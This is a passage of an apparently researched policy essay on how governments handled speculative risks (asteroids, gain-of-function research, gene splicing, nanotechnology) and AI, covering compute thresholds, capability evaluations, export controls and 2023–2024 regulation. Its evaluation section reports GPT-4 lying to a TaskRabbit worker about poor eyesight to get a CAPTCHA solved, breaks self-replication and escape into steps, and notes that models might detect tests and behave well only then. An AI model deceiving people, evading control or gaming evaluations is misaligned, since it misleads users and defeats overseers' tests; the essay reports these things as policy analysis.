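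Yet Congress attached no funding to the 2005 goal, and for years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, an amount below the travel budget for staff at its headquarters. Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, tells this history in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). SpaceNews reported in 2010 that spending on ways to protect Earth from an asteroid, as opposed to finding one, was well under $1 million a year. NASA's planetary defense budget rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019.

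The arguments for the search had not changed since 2005, so Dreier looks for a political cause. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one, and NASA used this to justify its first two large requests for more money. Later, when a laboratory in Maryland was about to run out of planetary missions to manage, Congress began paying for the laboratory's proposed asteroid deflection test before NASA had formally asked for it.

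SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* gives more credit to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. Dreier points out that the White House had already decided on the 2014 increase by then, so the explosion probably didn't cause it. But three-quarters of the growth up to 2019 came after that increase, and the explosion may well have contributed to it.

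Cost-benefit appraisal doesn't explain the budget either. The National Research Council estimated that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year worldwide, nearly all of them in very rare disasters. About four of the 91 would be American, an annual loss of about $58 million at $14.2 million per life. If foreigners count equally, the loss is $1.3 billion. An official could use these figures to defend a small budget or a large one, depending on whose deaths count and how long the results of an asteroid search stay useful. But it is hard to see how cost-benefit appraisal could justify spending $4 million in one year and $157 million ten years later on the same danger.

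In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit of almost 12 hours by about half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million. Neither asteroid threatened Earth, so the government paid to test a way to deflect asteroids before it knew of one that needed deflecting.

The search is still far behind. NASA had found only about 45 percent of the 140-metre objects by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The office in charge had one full-time civil servant. The expected cost of NEO Surveyor, a space telescope meant to complete the search, had risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its planned launch had slipped from 2026 to 2028. Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi* reports that NASA asked for only $40 million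 of the $170 million the telescope needed for 2023, and that Congress provided $90 million.

A written rule also requires NASA to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Asteroid 2024 YR4 met that threshold in January 2025, and by the end of February new observations had reduced its chance of impact to almost zero. Officials could act on a 1 percent chance because astronomers agreed on how to calculate it and knew which measurements would change it.

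### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus or microbe a new ability. Supporters hoped it would help with vaccines and show which natural strains to watch for. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

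On 17 October 2014 the American government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause followed a series of accidents at the government's own laboratories, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. In the best-known accident, dozens of government workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. None of the accidents involved an engineered virus or caused an outbreak. Officials therefore acted on evidence of laboratory mistakes, without an example of the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

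They also had no agreed probability. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiment, replied that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, far more than those of AI experts and superforecasters do.

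NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits, and also paid for a separate ethical analysis, according to a 2016 draft report by NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board. Rocco Casagrande, who led the eight-month study, presented the results to the board in January 2016. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, he calculated the risk of an accident as

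*risk = chance of infection outside the laboratory × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak*

His team broke accidents down into individual failures, simulated how an infection would spread, and ran the model with a range of values for each unknown. Where published research gave no figures, they interviewed laboratory workers.

The study also avoided the hardest question by comparing each altered virus with its natural relatives. If protective equipment fails equally often with both viruses, the failure rate cancels out when one risk is divided by the other, so nobody needs to know it. The study could therefore identify which experiments added the most danger without estimating how likely a pandemic was. The most dangerous product would be an influenza virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected.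 It would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified.

Casagrande calculated that theft and sabotage would be as dangerous as accidents if somebody secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. He did not try to estimate how likely such acts were. American officials had used this method, called break-even analysis, for counter-terrorism rules. His team assessed the benefits by asking whether safer research could provide the same knowledge, not by converting them into money.

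Officials can use a comparison of this kind to choose between experiments, but not to judge whether the natural baseline is itself acceptable. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015) that reviewers had less than a month to check a thousand-page report.

In December 2017 the health department announced that a panel would review proposals to create or use enhanced pandemic viruses before the department funded them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. A later, undated NIH statement mentions only two proposals that the panel had reviewed.

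Covid-19, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, made risky pathogen research a much more political subject. In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the range of experiments that needed special review (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). A year later President Trump suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous and ordered a new policy.

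That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm through any of seven outcomes, such as making a disease spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and possibly dangerous projects remain suspended until the new system is running.

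The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, thought agencies' implementation of it could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

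Part of the ban addresses a purely speculative risk, the creation of mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such microbes, which could then spread unchecked. The Trump administration had no past incident or estimated probability to rely on when it refused to fund this work, although in 2020 it had told agencies to regulate AI only for specific, identifiable risks.

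This seems to support the strong form of the ideological explanation, since no favoured industry stood to lose. But refusing a grant is also among the simplest policy instruments a government has, and the U.S. Government acknowledged that stopping privately funded research would take a further law. The same policy exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, and leaves a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

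### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA, and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that caused cancer or antibiotic resistance and then escape from the laboratory.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Researchers largely complied, though no law required them to.

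About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how gene-splicing work could resume. They agreed to base the precautions for each experiment on its estimated danger and to postpone the most dangerous ones. NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to use one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

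A committee could apply these rules without knowing the probability of an epidemic. It only had to rank experiments roughly and check things it could measure, such as air pressure in a room or the survival of bacteria. The worried scientists had designed the rules themselves.

The guidelines also gave researchers time to collect evidence. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and tested whether those bacteria could infect mice. They found this route far less dangerous than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake. Even if he was right, the restrictions, which were adopted without proof of danger, delayed some research for a few years and were then largely lifted.

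The guidelines were easy to enforce because compliance was a condition of public grants. It still is, according to a 2026 NIH summary. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). In the 1970s the federal government paid for most of this research, and few companies had a stake in it. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, was two months old when the guidelines came out. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, many of which would have extended controls to private companies. Scientists lobbied against them, new evidence made the danger look smaller, and none became law.

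The case also predates the rules that later officials worked under, since NIH published its guidelines almost five years before President Reagan's cost-benefit order. Much of that order's procedure would not have applied to grant conditions anyway, but the political climate was more favourable to precaution in 1976 than in 2016.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making things on the scale of billionths of a metre. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world, a scenario usually called "grey goo". After press reports in 2003 that the Prince of Wales was worried, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field.

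In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the two academies covered Drexler's machines in a few pages. They had heard no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future, and they directed regulators to more immediate problems. Their main concern was nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already putting into sunscreens and other products. No one had shown that these particles caused disease, but researchers knew that asbestos fibres and fine soot damaged the lungs, and that very small particles could behave differently from larger pieces of the same material.

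The academies recommended precaution for nanoparticles despite the lack of proof. They wanted regulators to treat the particles as new chemicals, have scientists check them before companies used them in consumer products, and keep them out of the environment as far as possible. They also proposed a research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year.

The government accepted most of the analysis but did not create the centre. In 2007 its own Council for Science and Technology found that the government had spent only about £3 million in five years on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, though it had announced £90 million in 2003 to help companies develop them. A voluntary reporting scheme for manufacturers received 13 submissions in two years. The European Union set stronger rules in 2009, requiring cosmetics companies to report nanomaterials in their products and list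 them on the label.

The nanoparticle case weakens the claim that a suitable policy instrument is enough to make governments act. British ministers already had chemicals laws, research councils and a respected report on how to use them, but they spent 30 times as much on promotion as on safety research. The weak form of the ideological explanation predicts this. Ministers might reply that the danger seemed modest and that nobody had fallen ill.

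Self-replicating machines had never caused a disaster, and there was no estimate of their probability and no policy instrument for controlling them. Evidence rules and missing instruments, the two explanations of the inaction on AI, would both predict neglect in such a case, but governments could also have neglected the danger because they correctly judged it to be small. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that useful nanotechnology did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. The American Congress had already made an inexpensive response to the danger. Its 2003 law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology also ordered a study of responsible development that was to include self-replicating machines.

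### The cases compared

The table divides nanotechnology into its two hazards and lists mirror organisms separately from viruses, because the evidence for them was so different.

| Hazard | Past event to point to | Estimable probability | Available instrument | Organised economic opposition | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Prehistoric disasters and Tunguska; injuries at Chelyabinsk in 2013 | Yes | Telescopes, later deflection | None; contractors benefited | Survey goals in 1998 and 2005, serious money after 2010 |
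| Viruses made more dangerous | Laboratory accidents, but no engineered pandemic | Disputed by a factor of millions | Grant conditions | Little; opposition mainly from scientists | Pause in 2014, review from 2017, funding ban in 2026 |
| Mirror organisms | None | No | Grant conditions | None | Funding ban in 2026 |
| Recombinant DNA | None | No | Containment, through grant conditions | Very little in 1976 | Guidelines in 1976, relaxed from 1979 |
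| Nanoparticles | Asbestos and soot, by analogy | No | Chemicals law and research funding | Some | Slow and mostly voluntary in Britain, EU rules from 2009 |
| Self-replicating machines | None | No | None beyond further study | None needed | A study in the United States |
| AI before 2023 | None | No | Research and monitoring, but no workable restriction | Yes, against broad regulation | Almost none |

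The asteroid case suggests that government can act without recent harm if it has a calculated probability and a policy instrument. NIH had only a policy instrument when it acted on recombinant DNA. Government therefore did not always need a recent disaster or a calculated probability to act, and any official who said before 2023 that it did was wrong about its history.

But there is another explanation for the action on asteroids and gene splicing: it cost little, and almost nobody with money objected. A few million dollars for telescopes threatened no industry, and the gene-splicing rules applied to scientists, most of whom had asked for them. Asteroid spending rose sharply only when it also served astronauts and a laboratory in Maryland. In Kingdon's terms, advocates had attached their solution to more popular problems.

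The limits of grant conditions make the two readings especially hard to separate. NIH could control gene splicing and virus research because it funded them. Private companies built the most advanced AI models, so grant conditions would not have covered them. The failed bills of 1977 and the 2026 policy show that controls on biology also stopped, or became much harder to impose, when research was privately funded. Beyond that point, the government no longer had an easy instrument, and it would have had to start restraining an industry.

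Agencies could have attached safety conditions to their AI grants but did not. One reason may be that AI researchers could not identify an equivalent to the sealed rooms that biologists knew how to build. Tests and thresholds that might have served that purpose appeared only after 2022.

The table also omits mainstream scientific opinion, which fits the pattern of government action about as well as any of its columns. Astronomers agreed about asteroids, and leading biologists asked for the gene-splicing rules. Most nanotechnologists dismissed grey goo, and virologists were divided while policy went back and forth. AI researchers were mostly sceptical in 2016, and governments acted in 2023 as many prominent researchers signed the statement about extinction. Officials may treat agreement among scientists as evidence when they have no data. That norm would be looser than the one AI risk advocates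 complained about, and advocates could satisfy it by persuading other researchers.

A few cases can disprove the claim that governments always need a certain kind of evidence before they act, but they can't show how often governments act without it. These cases are also famous partly because governments or leading scientists took the danger seriously. Many other speculative risks must have been dismissed in meetings and never led to a report. No government in these cases imposed a costly restriction on a large industry against its will before anyone had been harmed, though such a case would be the most informative comparison for AI.

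Ozone depletion is the closest example of a government acting on a predicted hazard before the damage was observed. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this, but the United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. Industry opposition therefore does not always prevent regulation when the evidence is theoretical. But officials had the chemists' calculation to work from, a ban on a named chemical was easy to write, and there were cheap substitutes for the gases in spray cans. There were none for refrigerators, and governments did not restrict that use until after the hole was reported.

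## How computing power and model tests gave governments something to act on

In 2023 governments began to use two policy instruments against catastrophic AI risk. One was the compute threshold, which applies legal duties to developers who train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The other was the capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or attack a computer network. Officials could use the threshold to decide which developers to regulate, then ask those developers to test their models.

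By 2018, researchers had suggested governing AI through computing power, and in 2022 they were testing a model for dangerous abilities, both before the political concern of 2023. This order of events gives some evidence about whether officials became concerned because they had policy instruments, or looked for instruments because they were concerned.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

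AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing power much more easily than the other two, for four reasons.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. A government could still miss one built underground, and it could know where a data centre is without knowing what its customers are doing there.

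Governments can also withhold chips. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip in use for one person's work is unavailable for another's. Published algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA.

Computing power is easy to count because chips have known speeds, while there is no similar measure of how good a company's researchers are. The supply of the best chips also depended on very few firms. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

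This matters because computing power strongly affects what a model can do. Developers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as they train it with more computation. Companies paid for more computation because it improved their models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

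Sastry and colleagues also explain why a government might want to intervene before a model goes on sale. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer. Once someone has leaked or stolen the finished model, officials have little chance of finding every copy. This is a serious objection to Britain's 2022 plan to regulate only how people used AI.

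### How to calculate training compute

For the kind of model behind modern chatbots, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

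A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need

*6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations*

This is just over the reporting threshold that President Biden set in October 2023. The table compares it with three earlier language models and a made-up model at the European threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
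| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Example at the EU threshold | 500 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Example at the US threshold | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A developer knows these numbers before training starts, so it can tell whether a rule will apply. It also cannot cross the American threshold of 10^26 operations by accident. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would take almost five months to reach the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of computing alone at roughly $100 million or more, so a developer on that scale can also afford to comply.

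A compute threshold largely solved the definition problem that critics of AI regulation raised in 2016, because almost all harmless AI products fall far below 10^26 operations.

But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. DeepMind used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla and Gopher, but Chinchilla did better on most tests because it had a better balance between parameters and data. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would need about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and would fall below a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time to compensate. They also point out that somebody could download a free model just below the threshold and train it further. A small, specialised model for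 designing toxins might never come near the threshold.

### From a research idea to export controls

Tim Hwang, a researcher affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, made the case for governing hardware in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018), five years before governments adopted compute thresholds. He noted that the 2016 White House report had mentioned powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. He called hardware a "tangible point of control" for people looking for policy levers, because hardware production was more centralised than software production and easier to monitor, and he named export controls as an existing tool. Hwang was mostly concerned with surveillance, jobs and rivalry between countries, and he warned that new methods might make computing power less important.

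Two months later OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), which showed that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. OpenAI advised people to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time.

Officials who read both in 2018 would have had the main ingredients of a compute threshold. But the largest run on OpenAI's chart produced AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, so a threshold set that year to catch the biggest runs would have covered it before any language model. Compute thresholds made much more sense after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the largest runs began to produce models with many different abilities. The claim that officials had no workable instrument is therefore fairly strong for the years up to 2020 and weaker for 2021 and 2022.

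By then some people in Washington understood the subject well. *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank there, used OpenAI's figures to estimate how much longer computing power could drive progress. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the centre's initial funding. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had joined the Biden White House in 2021, as had Ben Buchanan, who had written a paper at the centre on data, algorithms and computing power as the three inputs to AI.

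The American government first used computing power as a major way to influence AI in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China. It required licences to sell China the most advanced chips, chips for supercomputers, and equipment for its most modern chip factories. Officials set numerical limits, which covered, for example, factories making memory chips with 128 or more layers. If a Chinese company owned the factory, they would refuse the licence by default.

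In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The agency did not mention that people might lose control of AI, or any danger from models that American companies were training.

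This stated purpose fits the ideological explanation. But the Bureau of Industry and Security already had staff and a licensing system for controlling exports, and no agency had a similar system for supervising domestic training runs.

### From export controls to thresholds

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, set out how a government could check whether a company or another country was obeying rules on training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after the DeepMind model, proposed three steps:

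1. Each specialised chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, and inspectors check that this training would really have produced the saved copies.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a company's chips and left a trace on each of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time. Shavit compared the scheme to the inspections that stop countries from turning nuclear fuel into weapons.

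He said the plan was not "shovel-ready". It depended on solving open technical problems, and companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. So in early 2023, a treaty on training runs was still at the research stage. Requiring developers to report training runs was much easier, since they already had the figures.

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, such as DNA sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw roughly 127 megawatts at Amazon's rate of power use per chip.

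Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds later. But Biden did not require anyone to ask permission or to stop. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though one appeared to be above the threshold for biological models. At the growth rate they describe, the largest runs would increase tenfold in about 20 months, so the main threshold was a little above the industry's largest runs.

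The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center pointed out that this Cold War law gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. An earlier president could therefore have tried the same thing, which weakens the argument that American officials lacked legal authority. But Congress wrote the law mainly to secure military supplies, and officials might reasonably have been reluctant to stretch it to cover software before there was a crisis.

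In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 training operations for the AI Act. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU threshold was a tenth of the American one. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the EU threshold would cover a model that already existed.

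The EU had therefore filled the gap that its 2021 proposal had left for general-purpose models. But national ambition also influenced the final negotiations. In November, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American ones, and neither was known to have used as many as 10^25 operations to train a model. Setting the threshold there let governments regulate the biggest models while sparing their own companies the heaviest duties, at least for the time being, and this was partly why they could agree.

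### How a test turns a speculative claim into a measurement

To make the claim that an AI system might copy itself and escape human control testable, evaluators divided it into tasks that a model either completes or fails. To survive on its own, a model would have to get money, rent a computer, install a copy of itself there and keep it running.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. It eventually consulted more than 50, on subjects including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, and cyber-security. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) called this risk "speculative" and reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing it.

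The centre had let GPT-4 run programs and make plans. In the best-known episode, the model needed a person to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out robots. When a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cautions that people had given the model a great deal of help. The episode was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could carry out a plan alone, though it was good evidence that the model could produce a useful lie.

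On 17 March 2023, the centre's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, its own account of the tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude. The team then made its method more systematic. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents (language models connected to tools) and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading on the internet. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

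Developers could later report scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records that a newer model completed the full replication tasks in none of 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps. If the trials were independent and similar, a true success rate above about 3 percent would be unlikely. The UK institute later scored the steps separately, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), two models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other tasks. Officials can track scores like these from one model to the next, which they could not do with philosophical arguments.

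Failing to find a dangerous ability in a model is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability in 60 percent of the models that have it. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. If the test finds the ability, the chance rises to 100 percent, provided the test never gives false alarms.

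In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues describe why a test might miss something. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it reasoned much better when asked to work step by step. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only during tests. Developers might also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

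"Model evaluation for extreme risks" came out in May 2023, with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. It distinguishes whether a model can cause extreme harm from whether it tends to do so. The tendency is much harder to test, because a model that behaves well in a thousand situations may behave badly in the next. The paper therefore recommends treating a model as highly dangerous when its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued the wrong goals.

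This recommendation let officials write a rule without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The rule could apply whenever a model showed a certain ability, much as the 1976 guidelines on gene splicing matched precautions to types of experiment. But a test result does not show how much a rule would reduce the risk. It also would not satisfy a strict evidence norm, because a model that can help make a weapon has not yet hurt anyone.

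Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to track dangerous abilities, require outside audits of the most capable models, and make clear that nobody should release a model that poses extreme risks. In July, Anderljung and colleagues described the rest of a regulatory system: safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They admitted they did not yet have a definition of frontier AI precise enough for a law.

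Biden's order closely resembles the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The dangerous abilities they list include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order describes both in nearly the same words. The paper also gives the order's figure of 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, though in a version revised in November 2023, after the order. The matching number alone therefore cannot show who influenced whom, but the similarities suggest that officials and researchers were drawing on the same ideas.

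OpenAI had called self-replication speculative in March, but by the end of October the order required developers of models above the threshold to report any tests they had run for "self-replication or propagation". This requirement applied until official testing guidance was ready, and neither the developers nor the government had to show that the danger was real.

Britain set up its own organisation to test models. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, which was meant to help British industry as well as work on safety. In June it put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge, two months after he had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce hired researchers who could run capability evaluations, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley summit that month, leading companies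 agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, though no British law required companies to allow this.

### The concern or the instruments first

The new instruments arrived in the same months as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings of 2023.

| When | Computing power and model tests | Public events and government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and recruits outside testers | US chip controls; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
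| March 2023 | Test results for GPT-4; Shavit's inspection plan | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training; British white paper |
| April to June 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues on testing for extreme risks | British taskforce; statement on extinction; Sunak announces a summit |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues on regulating frontier models | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
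| October to December 2023 | Companies accept government testing in principle | US order; UK institute; EU agreement |

So much happened at once that the order of events within each country is more informative than the overall timing.

The United States government could regulate computing power before it was concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and that ability alone did not prompt the concern. On 4 October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of voluntary principles about matters such as discrimination and privacy. Three days later the same administration imposed the chip controls. Officials did not connect their worries about AI's effects on ordinary people with their ability to regulate computing power, and they asked nothing of the companies training the largest models.

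Officials seem to have searched for policy instruments because they were worried. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cyber-security dangers before release. The promises covered models more powerful than those already on the market, and the document named GPT-4 and a few others as the existing models for comparison. The White House therefore began to act before it had settled on a legal definition, and the compute threshold followed in October.

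Events in Britain followed a similar order. OpenAI published the GPT-4 tests on 14 March 2023, and in the white paper of 29 March ministers still put off regulating general-purpose models. This is only weak evidence that the tests failed to persuade ministers, who had at most two weeks to consider the results. But by early June Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and announced the summit, although nobody had published a test in the meantime that showed a model could cause a catastrophe.

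The people giving the warning had changed. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He then signed the statement on extinction, along with the heads of the three companies Sunak had met. British ministers seem to have responded to experts and companies whose judgement they trusted, and to a public that had been using ChatGPT for six months. They did not wait for the kind of proof they had demanded in their 2022 paper.

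Even if concern came first in both countries, the instruments could explain why it led to action so quickly. Britain in 2021 and 2023 offers a rough comparison. Little happened after the government acknowledged the danger in its 2021 strategy. When it became concerned again in 2023, it had a testing institute within about six months of the first large funding. By then there were evaluators to hire, published tests to copy and a few companies whose models were worth testing. In 2021 an institute would have had much weaker models to examine and almost no ways to find dangerous abilities in them.

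The comparison is imperfect because in 2023 the prime minister was personally interested and the subject was in the news every day. With that much attention, a government might have acted even without tests, for example by funding research. But it could hardly have set a 10^26 threshold for training compute, or asked companies for the results of self-replication tests, if researchers had not spent the previous five years working out how to measure compute and dangerous abilities. Like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, they had a solution ready when politicians looked for one.

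## What governments did once they had instruments, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023, governments could identify the most powerful models by training compute and had begun testing them for dangerous abilities. If a lack of evidence and instruments had been the only obstacle, governments should have acted as the tests improved. Since then, California and the European Union have adopted binding rules for frontier developers, and Britain has promised a law but not passed one. The US federal government repealed its reporting requirement for developers in January 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026 with voluntary measures.

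### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

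Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He wanted an approach "based on empirical evidence and science", a phrase Casper and colleagues quote. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

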